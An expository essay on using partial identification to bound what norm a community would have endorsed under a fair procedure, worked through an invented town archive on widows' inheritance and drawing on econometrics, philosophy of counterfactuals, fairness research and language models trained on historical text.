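# Partial identification of norms from biased historical records

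## Inferring a fair norm from an unfair record

Partial identification is a branch of statistics and econometrics for questions that the available data can narrow down but not settle. The analyst reports every answer that fits both the data and the assumptions she is willing to defend, rather than a single estimate. Econometricians developed much of it to handle missing or badly measured data, to model how people behave and interact, and to estimate the effects of treatments such as a drug or a policy. The same reasoning is relevant to the older problem of inferring what rule a community would have adopted under a fair procedure. There is little evidence beyond laws, court rolls and learned books, which come mostly from people who held power. Applying the methods to norms is an extrapolation. The mathematics carries over, but researchers have to argue case by case whether the assumptions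 do.

An invented example shows the problem at its smallest. A town archive preserves opinions on one rule, that a widow keeps the house when her husband dies. Every opinion in it comes from men with property, who made up 40% of the town's adults, and 30% of these men endorsed the rule. The other 60% of adults (women, servants, labourers) left no trace. Let q be the share of those unrecorded adults who would have endorsed the rule. Support in the whole town was then

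support = 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × q = 0.12 + 0.6q.

The archive provides the 0.12 but contains no information about q. A reader who reports 30% as the town's view is assuming that q is also 30%, and therefore that women and servants thought about widows' houses just as the propertied men did.

A norm here means a rule with a degree of support, the share of a stated group who would endorse it. The target to be learned is the support the rule would have had under a stated fair procedure, and rival accounts of a fair procedure give different targets. Turning a norm into a percentage makes the arithmetic possible but loses a good deal of information. Two townsmen may both endorse the widow's rule, one because her work helped to pay for the house and the other because the parish would otherwise have to feed her, but they will disagree if the widow is rich. Many who endorse it would want exceptions,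 such as for remarriage or for a husband who died in debt. A man may also endorse a second rule, that the eldest son takes the whole holding, without ever having had to choose between the two. The widow example is fully open to a criticism that Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) make of AI research in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They annotated 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in, which risks reducing complex, culturally situated ideas to binary choices.

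### Four faults of a record

The 60% in the example are people nobody asked. Victorian newspapers have the same fault on a large scale. According to *Whose news?* (Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), the nineteenth-century British press had strong commercial reasons to reflect the outlook of the propertied classes, and only a few papers addressed working-class readers, who were a large majority of the population. An archive containing every issue of every paper would therefore still have this slant.

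Texts also drop out of the record after they are written. Fire and damp destroy some, and more recently, selective scanning has left others out of databases. Beelen and colleagues measured the effect of selective scanning on the British Newspaper Archive, a partly commercial database of scanned papers, as it stood in 2021, with about 1,600 titles and 150 billion words. They compared it with Mitchell's Newspaper Press Directory, a Victorian trade guide that listed papers with their price and declared politics. Only about 20% of the titles once printed had reached the database. Liberal papers made up roughly 10% more of the scanned sample than of the press at large, and independent and neutral papers made up less. Selective scanning is a milder problem than destruction, since a library may still hold the unscanned papers and the directory lists what is missing, whereas a burnt archive usually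 has no such list. If a fire had destroyed half the propertied men's statements in the invented town, the 30% would describe only the surviving half, and the 0.12 would be uncertain as well.

How biased such a collection is depends on what it is compared with. Beelen and colleagues used three baselines: the actual mix of papers in the directory, an equal share for each political camp, and a compromise that gives extra weight to small camps. The collection is less representative of the actual mix for the 1860s, when the press was growing fast, and more representative again from 1870. Its bias relative to equal shares among the main camps falls over the century. A sample with no Radical papers could still look unbiased against the actual mix, because there were so few of them. Inferring a fair norm requires the same sort of choice between baselines, and counting the surviving pages can't determine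 which one to use.

In other cases the text survives, but the scribe has altered it. In the 1930s, interviewers working for the US government took down the memories of people who had lived under slavery. Frederick Douglass and others who escaped had published their own accounts, but the interviews reached a great many people whom nobody had asked before. Those people's words were written down by the interviewers. *Race and Place*, a computational study of 2,400 of the interviews, counted the 100 words most indicative of written dialect and found white interviewers significantly more likely to use them. The wording therefore depended on the interviewer, though the count cannot show which interviewers wrote down what they heard.

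The speakers also varied what they chose to tell. *I ain’t tellin’ white folks nuthin* (2018), a text analysis of the same interviews, found that former slaves spoke much more about whipping and slave patrols when the interviewer was Black. According to the Library of Congress, some informants thought the interviewer was a government representative who might relieve their poverty, and answered with flattery.

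Software that turns page images into text can also alter the record. Beelen and colleagues noticed that text-recognition errors were much more common among words typical of cheap newspapers than among those typical of expensive ones, possibly because of poorer paper and ink. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) finds that Black newspapers are under-represented in the benchmarks developers use to judge such software. The survey also cites a test on Russian manuscripts of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries in which 59% of an AI model's errors involved inserting anachronistic characters. In the town archive, alteration of any kind puts the 30% itself in doubt, because some of the men the clerk recorded as opponents may have said "yes, provided she does not remarry."

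The remaining fault can affect even a complete and accurate record, because the injustice itself may have shaped the views that people sincerely held. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) argues that acute inequalities often last because the deprived come to accept them as legitimate, so a lack of protest is poor evidence that there is no inequality. He discusses the observation that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or would answer for her family. Some writers had concluded that the notion of personal welfare was not viable in such a society. Sen disagrees, noting that such perceptions can change sharply when women take paid work outside the home or when the issue becomes political, and that undernourishment harms a person whatever she thinks of her situation.

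Sen was writing about well-being, and applying his argument to norms takes a further step. A widow who has never seen a house go to anyone but a son might sincerely say that hers should go to her son. Even if newly found statements by women gave the historian q exactly, q could still differ from what the same women would have endorsed under a fair procedure. But an analyst who feels free to discount any testimony as a product of oppression can replace it with whatever she already believes. The correction therefore has to be an explicit assumption, with a stated size, that others can dispute.

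### Identification and sampling error

Collecting more records of the same kind would not solve any of this. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that people often conflate when they talk about "more data". Sampling error, which he calls statistical imprecision, arises because the analyst sees only some of the cases she could have seen, and it vanishes as the sample grows. An identification problem remains however large the sample becomes. The economist Tjalling Koopmans drew the distinction formally in 1949 by supposing that the analyst already knows the full probability distribution of everything observable, then asking what she still could not work out.

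Suppose a historian copies out 200 of the propertied men's opinions, chosen at random from a very large archive. Her figure of 30% then has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. If she copies out ten times as many, the margin falls to about 2 points, but q could still be anything from 0 to 100%, because none of the added opinions is a servant's. Manski makes the same point about surveys with missing answers, where a bigger survey brings in more answers and more gaps. Only better data can help, and in the town that would mean a different kind of source, perhaps a servant's letters or the records of a neighbouring parish that did ask its women. Beelen and colleagues similarly note that even new digitisation of newspapers is no solution where a perspective is absent from the archive.

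A quantity is point-identified when unlimited data and the assumptions together leave only one possible value for it, and partially identified when they rule out some values but leave more than one. The remaining values form the identified set, which is an interval when the target is a single number and the set has no gaps. If the target is what the whole town would have said when asked, it is partially identified, because 0.12 + 0.6q must lie between 12% and 72%. The unknown q is itself not identified at all, because every value from 0 to 1 is consistent with the archive.

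According to Manski, researchers treated identification as all or nothing for most of the twentieth century. They added assumptions until they got a single answer, often knowing the assumptions were hard to defend, because they saw no other way to draw conclusions. There were scattered results on bounds, such as those the economist Ragnar Frisch published in 1934 for regressions with badly measured variables, but a coherent body of work took shape only in the 1990s.

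Some who still defend the older practice appeal to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Manski answers that he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and that nobody has shown that choosing by simplicity leads to good decisions. Biased records raise a further objection. The simplest hypothesis about the town is presumably that the unrecorded adults thought as the recorded ones did, so q = 30%, but choosing it treats the propertied men's opinion as the whole town's.

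### Language models trained on historical text

Developers now train AI systems on records of this kind and use the results as evidence of what people in the past believed. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an early example in *ProgressGym*. They worried that AI systems trained on present-day opinion would entrench its moral blind spots, and wanted systems that learn how moral views change over time. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and divided it into nine centuries. They then trained two sizes of Llama 3, a modern language model, further on each century's text, which produced 18 historical models, and used 5,104 questions to measure each model's values on 19 dimensions. The benchmark's tasks use these models as stand-ins for the people of their century. An AI system scores well when its values are close to those of the models or, in the forecasting task, to those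 of later centuries.

Legal text dominates the collection. By Qiu and colleagues' counts, about 1.75 million of some 1.83 million documents come from a single source, the Pile of Law, and the average document lengths imply that it supplies over two-thirds of all the characters. Almost everything is in English. Each model is one point in the 19-dimensional space, and the benchmark treats the century models as ground truth. This achieves point identification by assuming that a century's surviving books and laws represent everyone who lived in it. Qiu and colleagues were studying change over time and did not try to recover what a fair procedure would have produced. Their design seems to allow several models per century, one for each assumption about the people missing from the text.

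Llama 3 had also already learned from modern text, so present-day opinion may influence whatever the old books leave open. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that prompting a modern model with examples of period prose does not make it write in period style. Further training on period prose produced text that an automated judge could not distinguish from real period prose, though human readers still could. They tentatively concluded that a model may need to learn from period text from the start. They tested only style, and the results could differ for moral views.

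Several groups have since trained models from scratch on old text alone. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from 1700 to 1913. A collection of books from Harvard Library supplies 97.68% of the tokens, and the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, supply 0.07%. Servants and labourers did testify there, though their words were recorded only through a shorthand writer. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes a model trained on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875. Most are British, and 37% are parliamentary or legal.

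Luo and colleagues removed library stamps and other later additions to keep out anything from after 1913. Such filtering addresses hindsight but not the question of who wrote the books. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which reports on models trained only on Polish text from before 1918, acknowledges that a model's gaps "are those of its sources".

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who build such models, write in *History LLMs* that models with a strict cutoff date show promise for extending measures of attitudes and beliefs backwards in time. They also cite Ahmad's warning that uneven archival survival, digitisation and language dominance shape every such model. Their hope is reasonable for the beliefs of people who got into print, but for the rest of the population it requires an assumption about q.

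Checking one model against others does not supply that assumption. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four language models from four organisations misrepresent minority scripts in the same way, and attributes this to the written record, which was shaped over five centuries by who could write about whom. That inference is not secure, because the four organisations may well have trained on many of the same web pages. On either explanation, the models agree because their sources overlap or share a slant, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

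Benchmarks have the same limit. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses historical texts to test how well models represent English-language contexts between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the likelihood they gave to the correct answers, commercial models were well ahead at writing answers freely, and no model was fully persuasive. A test of this kind measures fit to what people wrote down. A model of the invented town that perfectly reproduced the propertied men's opinions would get full marks whether q was 5% or 95%.

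## What a fair procedure would have produced

Suppose letters found in the town prove that 60% of the women, servants and labourers missing from the archive would have endorsed the rule that a widow keeps the house, so q is 0.6. The historian now knows what every adult thought, but she still can't tell whether a fair procedure would have adopted the rule, because different definitions of "fair procedure" give different answers.

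A fair procedure could count every adult equally, which makes support 0.12 + 0.6q, or 48%. It could instead treat the propertied men and everyone else as two parties to a settlement, each with half the weight, which makes support 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5q, or 45%. Or perhaps only the unrecorded should decide, since the propertied men have had a say for centuries. Support is then q, or 60%.

| Procedure | Support | Support at q = 60% | q needed for a majority |
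|---|---|---|---|
| Every adult counts equally | 0.12 + 0.6q | 48% | above 63.3% |
| The two groups have equal weight | 0.15 + 0.5q | 45% | above 70% |
| Only the unrecorded decide | q | 60% | above 50% |

If q were 30%, the same as among the propertied men, all three formulas would give 30% and the choice of weights wouldn't matter. As q rises, their results diverge. All three give a majority when q is above 70% and none does when q is 50% or below, but between those values the verdict depends on the formula.

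Giving the two groups equal weight makes one propertied man count as much as one and a half servants. Letting only the unrecorded decide has a less obvious flaw. The line between recorded and unrecorded people depends on whom the clerks wrote down, and no theory of fairness would justify choosing an electorate that way. If half the town's adults were women, then women made up 50 percentage points of the unrecorded 60% and men without property the other 10. With support of 66% among the women and 30% among those men, q would be 60%, but a vote among women alone would give 66%.

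### What a fair procedure has to specify

A usable account of a fair procedure must specify who takes part, how much each person counts, whether they discuss the matter before deciding, and how much of the earlier injustice to undo.

Researchers who audit AI systems for fairness also face the question of who takes part. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, call it the choice of a reference population. They imagine a firm with such a bad history that women know not to apply. Its hiring may look fair relative to its applicants, but only because its reputation has changed who applies. They conclude that no universal solution exists and that auditors should state and defend their choice. Widows who lost their houses may likewise have moved away from the town, in which case neither the 40% nor the 60% includes the people with most at stake.

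Discussion can change every number in the formulas. Suppose the propertied men had to listen to widows before voting, and their endorsement rose from the archive's 30% to 40% while q stayed at 60%. Support among all adults, calculated with the 40% instead of the 30%, would be 0.16 + 0.36, or 52%, and the rule would pass.

Philosophers disagree about whether a vote is the right model. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguishes three relations between a procedure and a just result. When one person cuts a cake and takes the last slice, the result can be judged by an independent standard (equal slices), and the procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial also has an independent standard, that the guilty and only the guilty should be convicted, but no procedure is sure to meet it. In what Rawls calls pure procedural justice, such as a series of fair bets, no independent standard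 exists, and the result is fair because the procedure was. He adds that in this last case the procedure must actually take place, so nobody can defend a distribution of money on the grounds that fair bets could have led to it.

That is a problem for anyone reconstructing a norm. If the fairness of the widow's rule is purely procedural, a vote that never happened gives it no authority. The best reply seems to be that the reconstruction only describes the support a rule would have had. This can undermine the claim that the old rule represented the whole town, but a further argument is needed before the reconstructed rule binds anyone.

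Rawls's own procedure for choosing principles of justice is a hypothetical "original position", in which people choose without knowing their place in society. It does not involve counting votes. He intended it for a society's basic institutions, so applying it to one rule about houses is an extrapolation. A chooser wouldn't know whether she was the widow or the eldest son. Since everyone would reason from the same information, they would all reach the same answer, and support would be 0 or 100% whatever the value of q.

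Jürgen Habermas objects to settling such questions by solitary reasoning. He holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in a discussion that excludes nobody and in which only the better argument counts. He wants an actual discussion because people can be wrong about their own interests and other people's. Support of 60% would fall well short of this standard, though Habermas accepts majority votes in legislation as a pause in an argument that can resume later. A historian who adopts his standard has to work out how the discussion would have gone, and even an exact value of q is only a starting point.

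### Views formed under oppression

The hardest choice is how much injustice to undo, partly because injustice affects what people want. The smallest change would be to let everyone vote on the day of the decision. But a servant who voted freely that day would still depend on her master for food afterwards, and her upbringing would still affect what she wanted.

Jon Elster analysed such cases in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He calls a preference adaptive when it shifts to fit what a person can get, without her choosing or noticing the shift. He contrasts this with deliberately changing one's desires, as a Stoic does when he trains himself to want less. Both can produce the same testimony, so we cannot tell them apart from a record of what people said. Sen describes the same phenomenon when he argues that deprived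 people often come to accept their situation. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes an Indian labourer named Jayamma who carried bricks for years at lower pay than the men and did not complain, because she took this to be how things were. Nussbaum concludes that preferences are not a sufficient guide to justice and proposes a list of capabilities that every person should have, including being able to hold property.

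For the town, this means choosing between the views the unrecorded adults held and the views they would have formed without the injustice. Even a small difference between the two could change the majority view. If one in ten of the unrecorded opponents objected only because they had never known anything else, correcting for this raises q from 60% to 64% and support among all adults from 48% to 50.4%. The correction could also lower support. Some women may have endorsed the widow's rule because they could imagine nothing better, and after a freer upbringing might have preferred a rule that gave wives half the house during the marriage. The propertied men's 30% needs the same scrutiny, since privilege also shapes opinions.

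Critics call such corrections paternalistic because the historian tells women who can no longer answer that they did not know their own minds, when they may have understood their situation well. A widow who gave up the house in exchange for a room and her son's protection may have made the best bargain available, and her accepting it is no evidence that she thought it fair.

Nussbaum replies that her list protects options without requiring anyone to use them. A widow with a right to the house may still hand it to her son. She also points out that every system of rights overrides somebody's preferences, including those of men who want to keep controlling their wives' property. A historian can add that taking the old testimony at face value is not neutral, because it lets the old rule influence how it is judged. These replies justify some correction but don't determine its size, so the historian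 should report support both with and without it.

### Counterfactuals without a single answer

"If the town had decided fairly, it would have adopted the rule" is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise. In the most popular philosophical analysis, from David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, a counterfactual is true if its conclusion holds in all the possible worlds where its supposition holds and that are otherwise closest to the actual world. Which worlds count as closest depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives an example from W. V. O. Quine. If Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his brutality, or catapults if it is about his weapons. Lewis did not think the vagueness of closeness was a defect, since counterfactuals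 are vague in the same way.

Sometimes several worlds are equally close. *What If Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?* (Shaffer, 2016) discusses another of Quine's examples. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Neither change seems smaller than the other. On Lewis's theory, both answers are false. Stalnaker considers them indeterminate, borrowing a technique called supervaluation. Under supervaluation, a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise.

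If the three procedures in the table are equally acceptable ways of making "fairly" precise, then on Stalnaker's theory the statement that the rule would have had a majority is indeterminate at q = 60%, because the procedures disagree. At q = 75% they give 57%, 52.5% and 75%, which are all majorities, so the statement is true. On Lewis's theory, if the procedures correspond to equally close worlds, it is false at q = 60% that the rule would have had a majority and also false that it would not. Mandelkern notes in *Talking about worlds* that Lewis conceded that denying both sounds like a contradiction. Shaffer thinks the difficulty concerns what we have reason to accept rather than what is true. Supposing that the composers were compatriots permits either conclusion about their shared nationality, and since both require equally large changes to our other beliefs, we have no reason to prefer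 one.

A historian can leave this dispute open for most purposes. Lewis and Stalnaker would both allow her to say that support would have been between 45% and 60%, because that is true under all three procedures, but she could not make a more specific claim.

Chance widens the range further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alan Hájek's view that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, because physics leaves some tiny chance that things would have gone differently. His example is air molecules leaving an office by quantum tunnelling. The result of a town meeting could depend on much more ordinary chances, such as who spoke first or who stayed home with a fever, so the same fair procedure might have produced different norms on different days.

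Lewis later ranked the things that make worlds close. The closest worlds, on his ranking, match actual history exactly for as long as possible and then diverge through some small exception to the laws of nature. In the town, history would run unchanged until the eve of the decision, when the council would suddenly admit everybody. All the effects of earlier exclusion on people's opinions would remain. The closest fair town is therefore the least reformed one. This may be the natural reading of the English sentence, but it is the wrong target for someone worried about adaptive preferences, who has to choose a more distant world and give moral reasons for it.

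Going further back raises another problem. If women in the town had been free to inherit two centuries earlier, people would have married differently and had children at different times, and hardly any of the adults in the example would have existed. Derek Parfit made this problem famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and it is a standard objection to claims for compensation over old injustices. So there is no answer to the question of what these particular servants would have said in a town with a just past. The historian can ask instead what people in certain positions, such as widows or labourers, would have endorsed. This avoids the problem but makes the arithmetic less certain, because a town with a fairer past would probably not have had the same 40% of propertied men.

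### Changing a person or changing the procedure

Machine learning has a precise definition of fairness that also uses counterfactuals. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction or decision fair to an individual if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. Let A be a protected attribute such as sex, X the person's other recorded features, U the unobserved background factors, and Ŷ the decision. Then Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

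P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible decision y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. The subscript A←a′ means that the analyst sets the attribute to a′ and lets everything that depends on it change as well. To calculate this she needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. She uses what is known about the person to infer the likely values of U, replaces the person's actual sex with the other value, and recomputes the decision. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the equations is a strong assumption.

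In one of their examples, aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars and have more accidents. Members of a certain race also tend to buy red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A car insurer that charges more for red cars doesn't use race, but its policy is still counterfactually unfair, because changing a customer's race would change the likely colour of the car and therefore the premium. A decision is sure to be counterfactually fair if it relies only on factors that the protected attribute doesn't influence.

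The definition suits decisions about individuals, but it doesn't describe how a norm should be made. Applying it to the town would mean comparing how a judge treats a widow with how he would have treated a widower. A rule that evicts every surviving spouse would satisfy the definition even if propertied men made it alone, and one that protects only widows would violate it even if the whole town adopted it after an open debate.

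Still, researchers who use the definition have had to decide how far back to go. Kusner and colleagues argue that if a child's race is a protected attribute, the mother's race should be one too, because it is a cause of the child's. Applying the same reasoning to earlier ancestors leads back to the problem of different people. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue more generally that nobody can apply the definition before choosing which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes them close to the actual one.

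Researchers have also long disputed whether race or sex can be a cause at all. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that the effect of such an attribute is undefined, because nobody can manipulate it. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks", many separate features that researchers should specify. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, avoid the problem by taking the encounter between police and civilian as their unit of analysis. They imagine replacing the civilian with a person of a different racial identity in the same encounter, at the same place and time. They warn that this leaves out earlier injustice, such as a decision to send more officers to communities of colour.

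Holland's objection has less force against the reconstruction of norms as long as the historian imagines changing only the procedure, since women can be added to a vote without any of them becoming a man. The objection applies again if the historian corrects for adaptive preferences by asking what a particular woman would have thought if she had been brought up as a boy.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claim that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to requiring that favourable decisions be equally common in each group, which is much simpler and needs no counterfactuals. Silva, one of the definition's originators, rejects the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Old court rolls usually have incomplete data on group membership. According to *AI Fairness Beyond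 Complete Demographics* (2025), measures that count how many decisions would change if people's group changed cannot be applied directly to such data. Fawkes and colleagues therefore treat the share of changed decisions as a quantity that the data may only bound.

### Extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) comes closer to asking what people would have endorsed under better conditions. It suggests that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky names three ways such a prediction can go wrong. Spread is unpredictability, as when a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is inconsistency, as when she won't want the banana if she gets it but will complain if she doesn't. Distance is how hard it would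 be to explain the prediction to her present self.

Spread resembles the range of answers in the widow example. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. He says a young AI facing too much spread and muddle should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. He also wanted predicted objections to keep their force at greater distances than predicted requests, though later in the same essay he made his rules about influence optional. His scheme weights preferences by strength of feeling, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. In the town at q = 60%, the 48% who favour the widow's rule could prevail over a lukewarm 52%, which would not happen in any of the head counts under equal votes.

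One way to limit the corrections that critics call paternalistic is to consider how far each departs from the person's actual views. Yudkowsky holds that someone helping another person should not extrapolate her views beyond the point where she would readily agree, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of interfering. Predicting that a servant would change her mind on hearing that widows in the next parish keep their houses takes a much shorter extrapolation than predicting what she would think after a different childhood, so a historian should be correspondingly less confident about the second prediction.

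Yudkowsky starts from people alive now, as does the later summary in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, so the dead affect the result only through the living. Applying his scheme to a town's vanished servants extends it beyond what he proposed. The AI he imagines could also examine a person's brain, whereas the historian has a few letters. He recognised that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final results, and was content with any that left humanity in a good place to live. Someone asking what a particular town would have endorsed can't accept an answer on that basis.

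Even the order of the steps may matter. A commenter in the online discussion *CEV* argued that the further one extrapolates each person's wishes, the harder they are to make cohere, and that it would be better to find humanity's common wishes before extrapolating. If the town's actual opinions are combined first, the view to be extrapolated is that of the 52% majority against the rule. Correcting individuals first, with one unrecorded opponent in ten changing sides, produces a narrow majority in favour.

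### Uncertainty about facts and disagreement about fairness

If the historian reports that support was between 45% and 60%, she may lack evidence, or her readers may disagree about what is fair. A newly found letter can narrow the range for q, but readers could still disagree about whether two unequal groups deserve equal weight. The historian has to decide whether to report both kinds of doubt in a single set.

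Suppose the letters had only placed q between 55% and 65%. Each procedure then has its own identified set. Support is 45% to 51% if every adult counts equally, 42.5% to 47.5% if the groups have equal weight, and 55% to 65% if only the unrecorded decide. Merging these into one interval gives 42.5% to 65%, which includes 53%, a figure that none of the procedures produces for any admissible q. The merged interval also hides the fact that further searching matters only to those who count every adult equally, since support is already known to be below 50% if the groups have equal weight and above 50% if only the unrecorded decide.

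Averaging the results of the three procedures is worse. At q = 60% the mean is 51%, a majority for the rule, although only one of the three procedures produces a majority. Such an average is a compromise that perhaps no party to the dispute would accept as fair, whereas an average over values of q can at least reflect evidence about which values are likely.

A single combined set is still useful. A court that must rule today on whether local tradition supports the widow cannot wait for philosophers to agree on which procedure is fair, and a conclusion that holds under every procedure and every admissible q is as safe as this evidence allows. Doubts about the facts and doubts about fairness also cannot be cleanly separated. How far the propertied men would have changed their minds after listening to widows is a question of fact, but it matters only to people who think a fair procedure includes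 discussion. It is sensible to label each range with the procedure that produced it, since readers can combine the labelled ranges themselves but cannot recover the labels from the combined set.

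## Worst-case bounds and the assumptions that narrow them

Without the letters, the historian knows only that q, like any share, lies between 0 and 1. That is still enough to rule out some answers for the whole town. Manski derives such bounds from the law of total probability, which builds up the probability for a whole population from the probabilities for its parts. Let y = 1 if an adult would have endorsed the widow's rule and y = 0 if not. Let z = 1 if the archive contains that adult's opinion and z = 0 if it doesn't. Then

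P(y = 1) = P(y = 1 | z = 1) × P(z = 1) + P(y = 1 | z = 0) × P(z = 0),

where the vertical bar means "given that". With the town's figures, where P(y = 1 | z = 0) is the unknown q, this becomes the familiar 0.12 + 0.6q. Letting q run from 0 to 1 gives the identified set [0.12, 0.72]. Its width is 0.60, exactly the share of adults whose opinions are missing. These are the worst-case bounds, which assume nothing about the people left out.

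The other two procedures need only a change of weights. If a procedure gives the recorded men a total weight of w, support lies between 0.30w and 0.30w + (1 − w). Equal weight for the two groups gives [0.15, 0.65], and a decision by the unrecorded alone gives [0, 1]. The width of the interval is now the weight given to the unrecorded, so giving more say to people the clerks ignored makes the result less certain. A historian who wants a narrow answer therefore has a motive to choose a procedure that favours the propertied men.

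No bound in this family can establish whether a majority of all adults would have endorsed the rule. To prove a majority, the recorded endorsers would have to make up more than half of the town's adults, but propertied men are only 40% of them. Even if every propertied man had endorsed the rule, the set would have been [0.40, 1].

### Sharp bounds

An identified set should contain exactly the values that the data and assumptions allow. In *Econometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2019) calls such a set sharp and a larger set that contains it an outer region. A reported range of 10% to 75% for support would be true, but it would be an outer region because the archive already rules out 11% and 74%. Outer regions are often easier to calculate and are sometimes good enough.

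Molinari warns that even simple problems need care. Suppose the clerk had asked each propertied man whether the house should go to the widow, the eldest son or the parish, and 30% chose the widow, 50% the son and 20% the parish. Support in the whole town is then between 20% and 80% for the son and between 12% and 72% for the widow. Each interval is sharp. But 45% support for the widow and 50% for the son cannot both hold, even though each figure lies within its interval, because they leave only 5% for the parish and the propertied men who chose the parish are 8% of the town. A historian reconstructing several norms from one archive therefore loses information if she bounds each norm separately and then treats every combination as possible.

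### Missing at random

A popular way to get a single answer from incomplete data is to assume that the data are missing at random. This means that, given what the historian can observe, whether the archive contains a person's opinion doesn't depend on what the opinion was. In the town, the assumption sets P(y = 1 | z = 0) equal to P(y = 1 | z = 1), so q is 30% and support is exactly 30% under all three procedures.

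The answer would then be 30% whether the unrecorded were 5% of the town or 95%, because the historian has in effect assumed that servants and women held the same opinions as the propertied men, in the same proportions.

The assumption is reasonable in an ideal randomised experiment, where everyone takes the assigned treatment and nobody drops out, because chance alone determines whose response to a drug the researcher sees. Manski thinks this may be the only setting in which scientists agree that the assumption is highly credible. Town clerks did not choose their witnesses at random, so this justification does not apply to their records.

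A milder version applies the assumption within groups, so that recorded servants are taken to represent unrecorded servants, and recorded women to represent unrecorded women. This version is easier to defend, and many statisticians use it when they fill gaps in survey data. But it requires some recorded people in every group, and the archive has no servants and no women, so it fails for the groups that were most thoroughly excluded.

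The historian also cannot test the assumption that q is 30%. It concerns only people who are absent from the archive, so no entry could contradict it, and its agreement with the surviving evidence does not support it. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, distinguishes such assumptions about the missing outcomes from assumptions about the population as a whole.

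### Assuming a direction

The historian may be willing to assume that the unrecorded endorsed the rule at least as often as the propertied men did. Then q is at least 30%, and support among all adults lies between 30% and 72%. With equal group weights the set is [0.30, 0.65], and if only the unrecorded decide it is [0.30, 1].

Self-interest gives some support to this assumption. If half the town's adults were women, they made up most of the unrecorded, and a wife had an obvious reason to want a rule that would let her keep her home. But many servants had no house to keep, and sons without property might have hoped to inherit one. Sen also argues that deprived people often accept their situation as legitimate, so women who had accepted the existing rule might have endorsed a change even less often than the men. The assumption is therefore easier to defend as a claim about what women would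 have thought after a freer upbringing than about what they did think.

A historian who made the opposite assumption, that q is at most 30%, would get [0.12, 0.30] and could rule out a majority under all three procedures. The archive fits both assumptions equally well, so any argument for choosing one over the other has to come from outside the archive.

Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, describe two assumptions of this kind that economists make about schooling and that are easy to confuse. Monotone treatment selection is the assumption that people who chose more schooling would on average have earned at least as much as other people at any given level of schooling. Monotone treatment response is the assumption that more schooling would never lower the same person's wage. The assumption that q is at least 30% resembles monotone treatment selection because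 it compares different people, the unrecorded and the recorded.

The second assumption, monotone response, becomes useful if a fair procedure includes discussion. In studies of treatments, researchers treat the outcome a patient would have had under a treatment she didn't receive as missing data. Similarly, if the town never held an open discussion, every adult's opinion after such a discussion is missing, including the propertied men's. The worst-case set for equal counting is then [0, 1] instead of [0.12, 0.72]. If hearing the widows would never have turned an endorser into an opponent, the 12% of adults on record as endorsers would still have endorsed the norm, and the set narrows to [0.12, 1]. Molinari points out that bounds under monotone response can be informative even when nobody received the treatment in question. Extending this result to town meetings is a shaky extrapolation, because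 a discussion open to widows would also be open to eldest sons, who might turn some endorsers into opponents.

Partial evidence about the missing people can also narrow the set. Surveys often record income only as a bracket. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a later version of Molinari's survey article, gives the rule for such data. The average of everyone's lowest possible value is the lower bound, and the average of everyone's highest possible value is the upper bound. Similarly, if a magistrate's letter reported that between half and three-quarters of the town's women favoured the widow's rule, and women were half the adults, they would contribute between 25 and 37.5 percentage points of support. The men without property would contribute from 0 to 10 points and the propertied men 12, as before, so total support would be between 37% and 59.5%. These bounds assume that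 the magistrate was honest and had asked women beyond his own circle.

### Other towns and other periods

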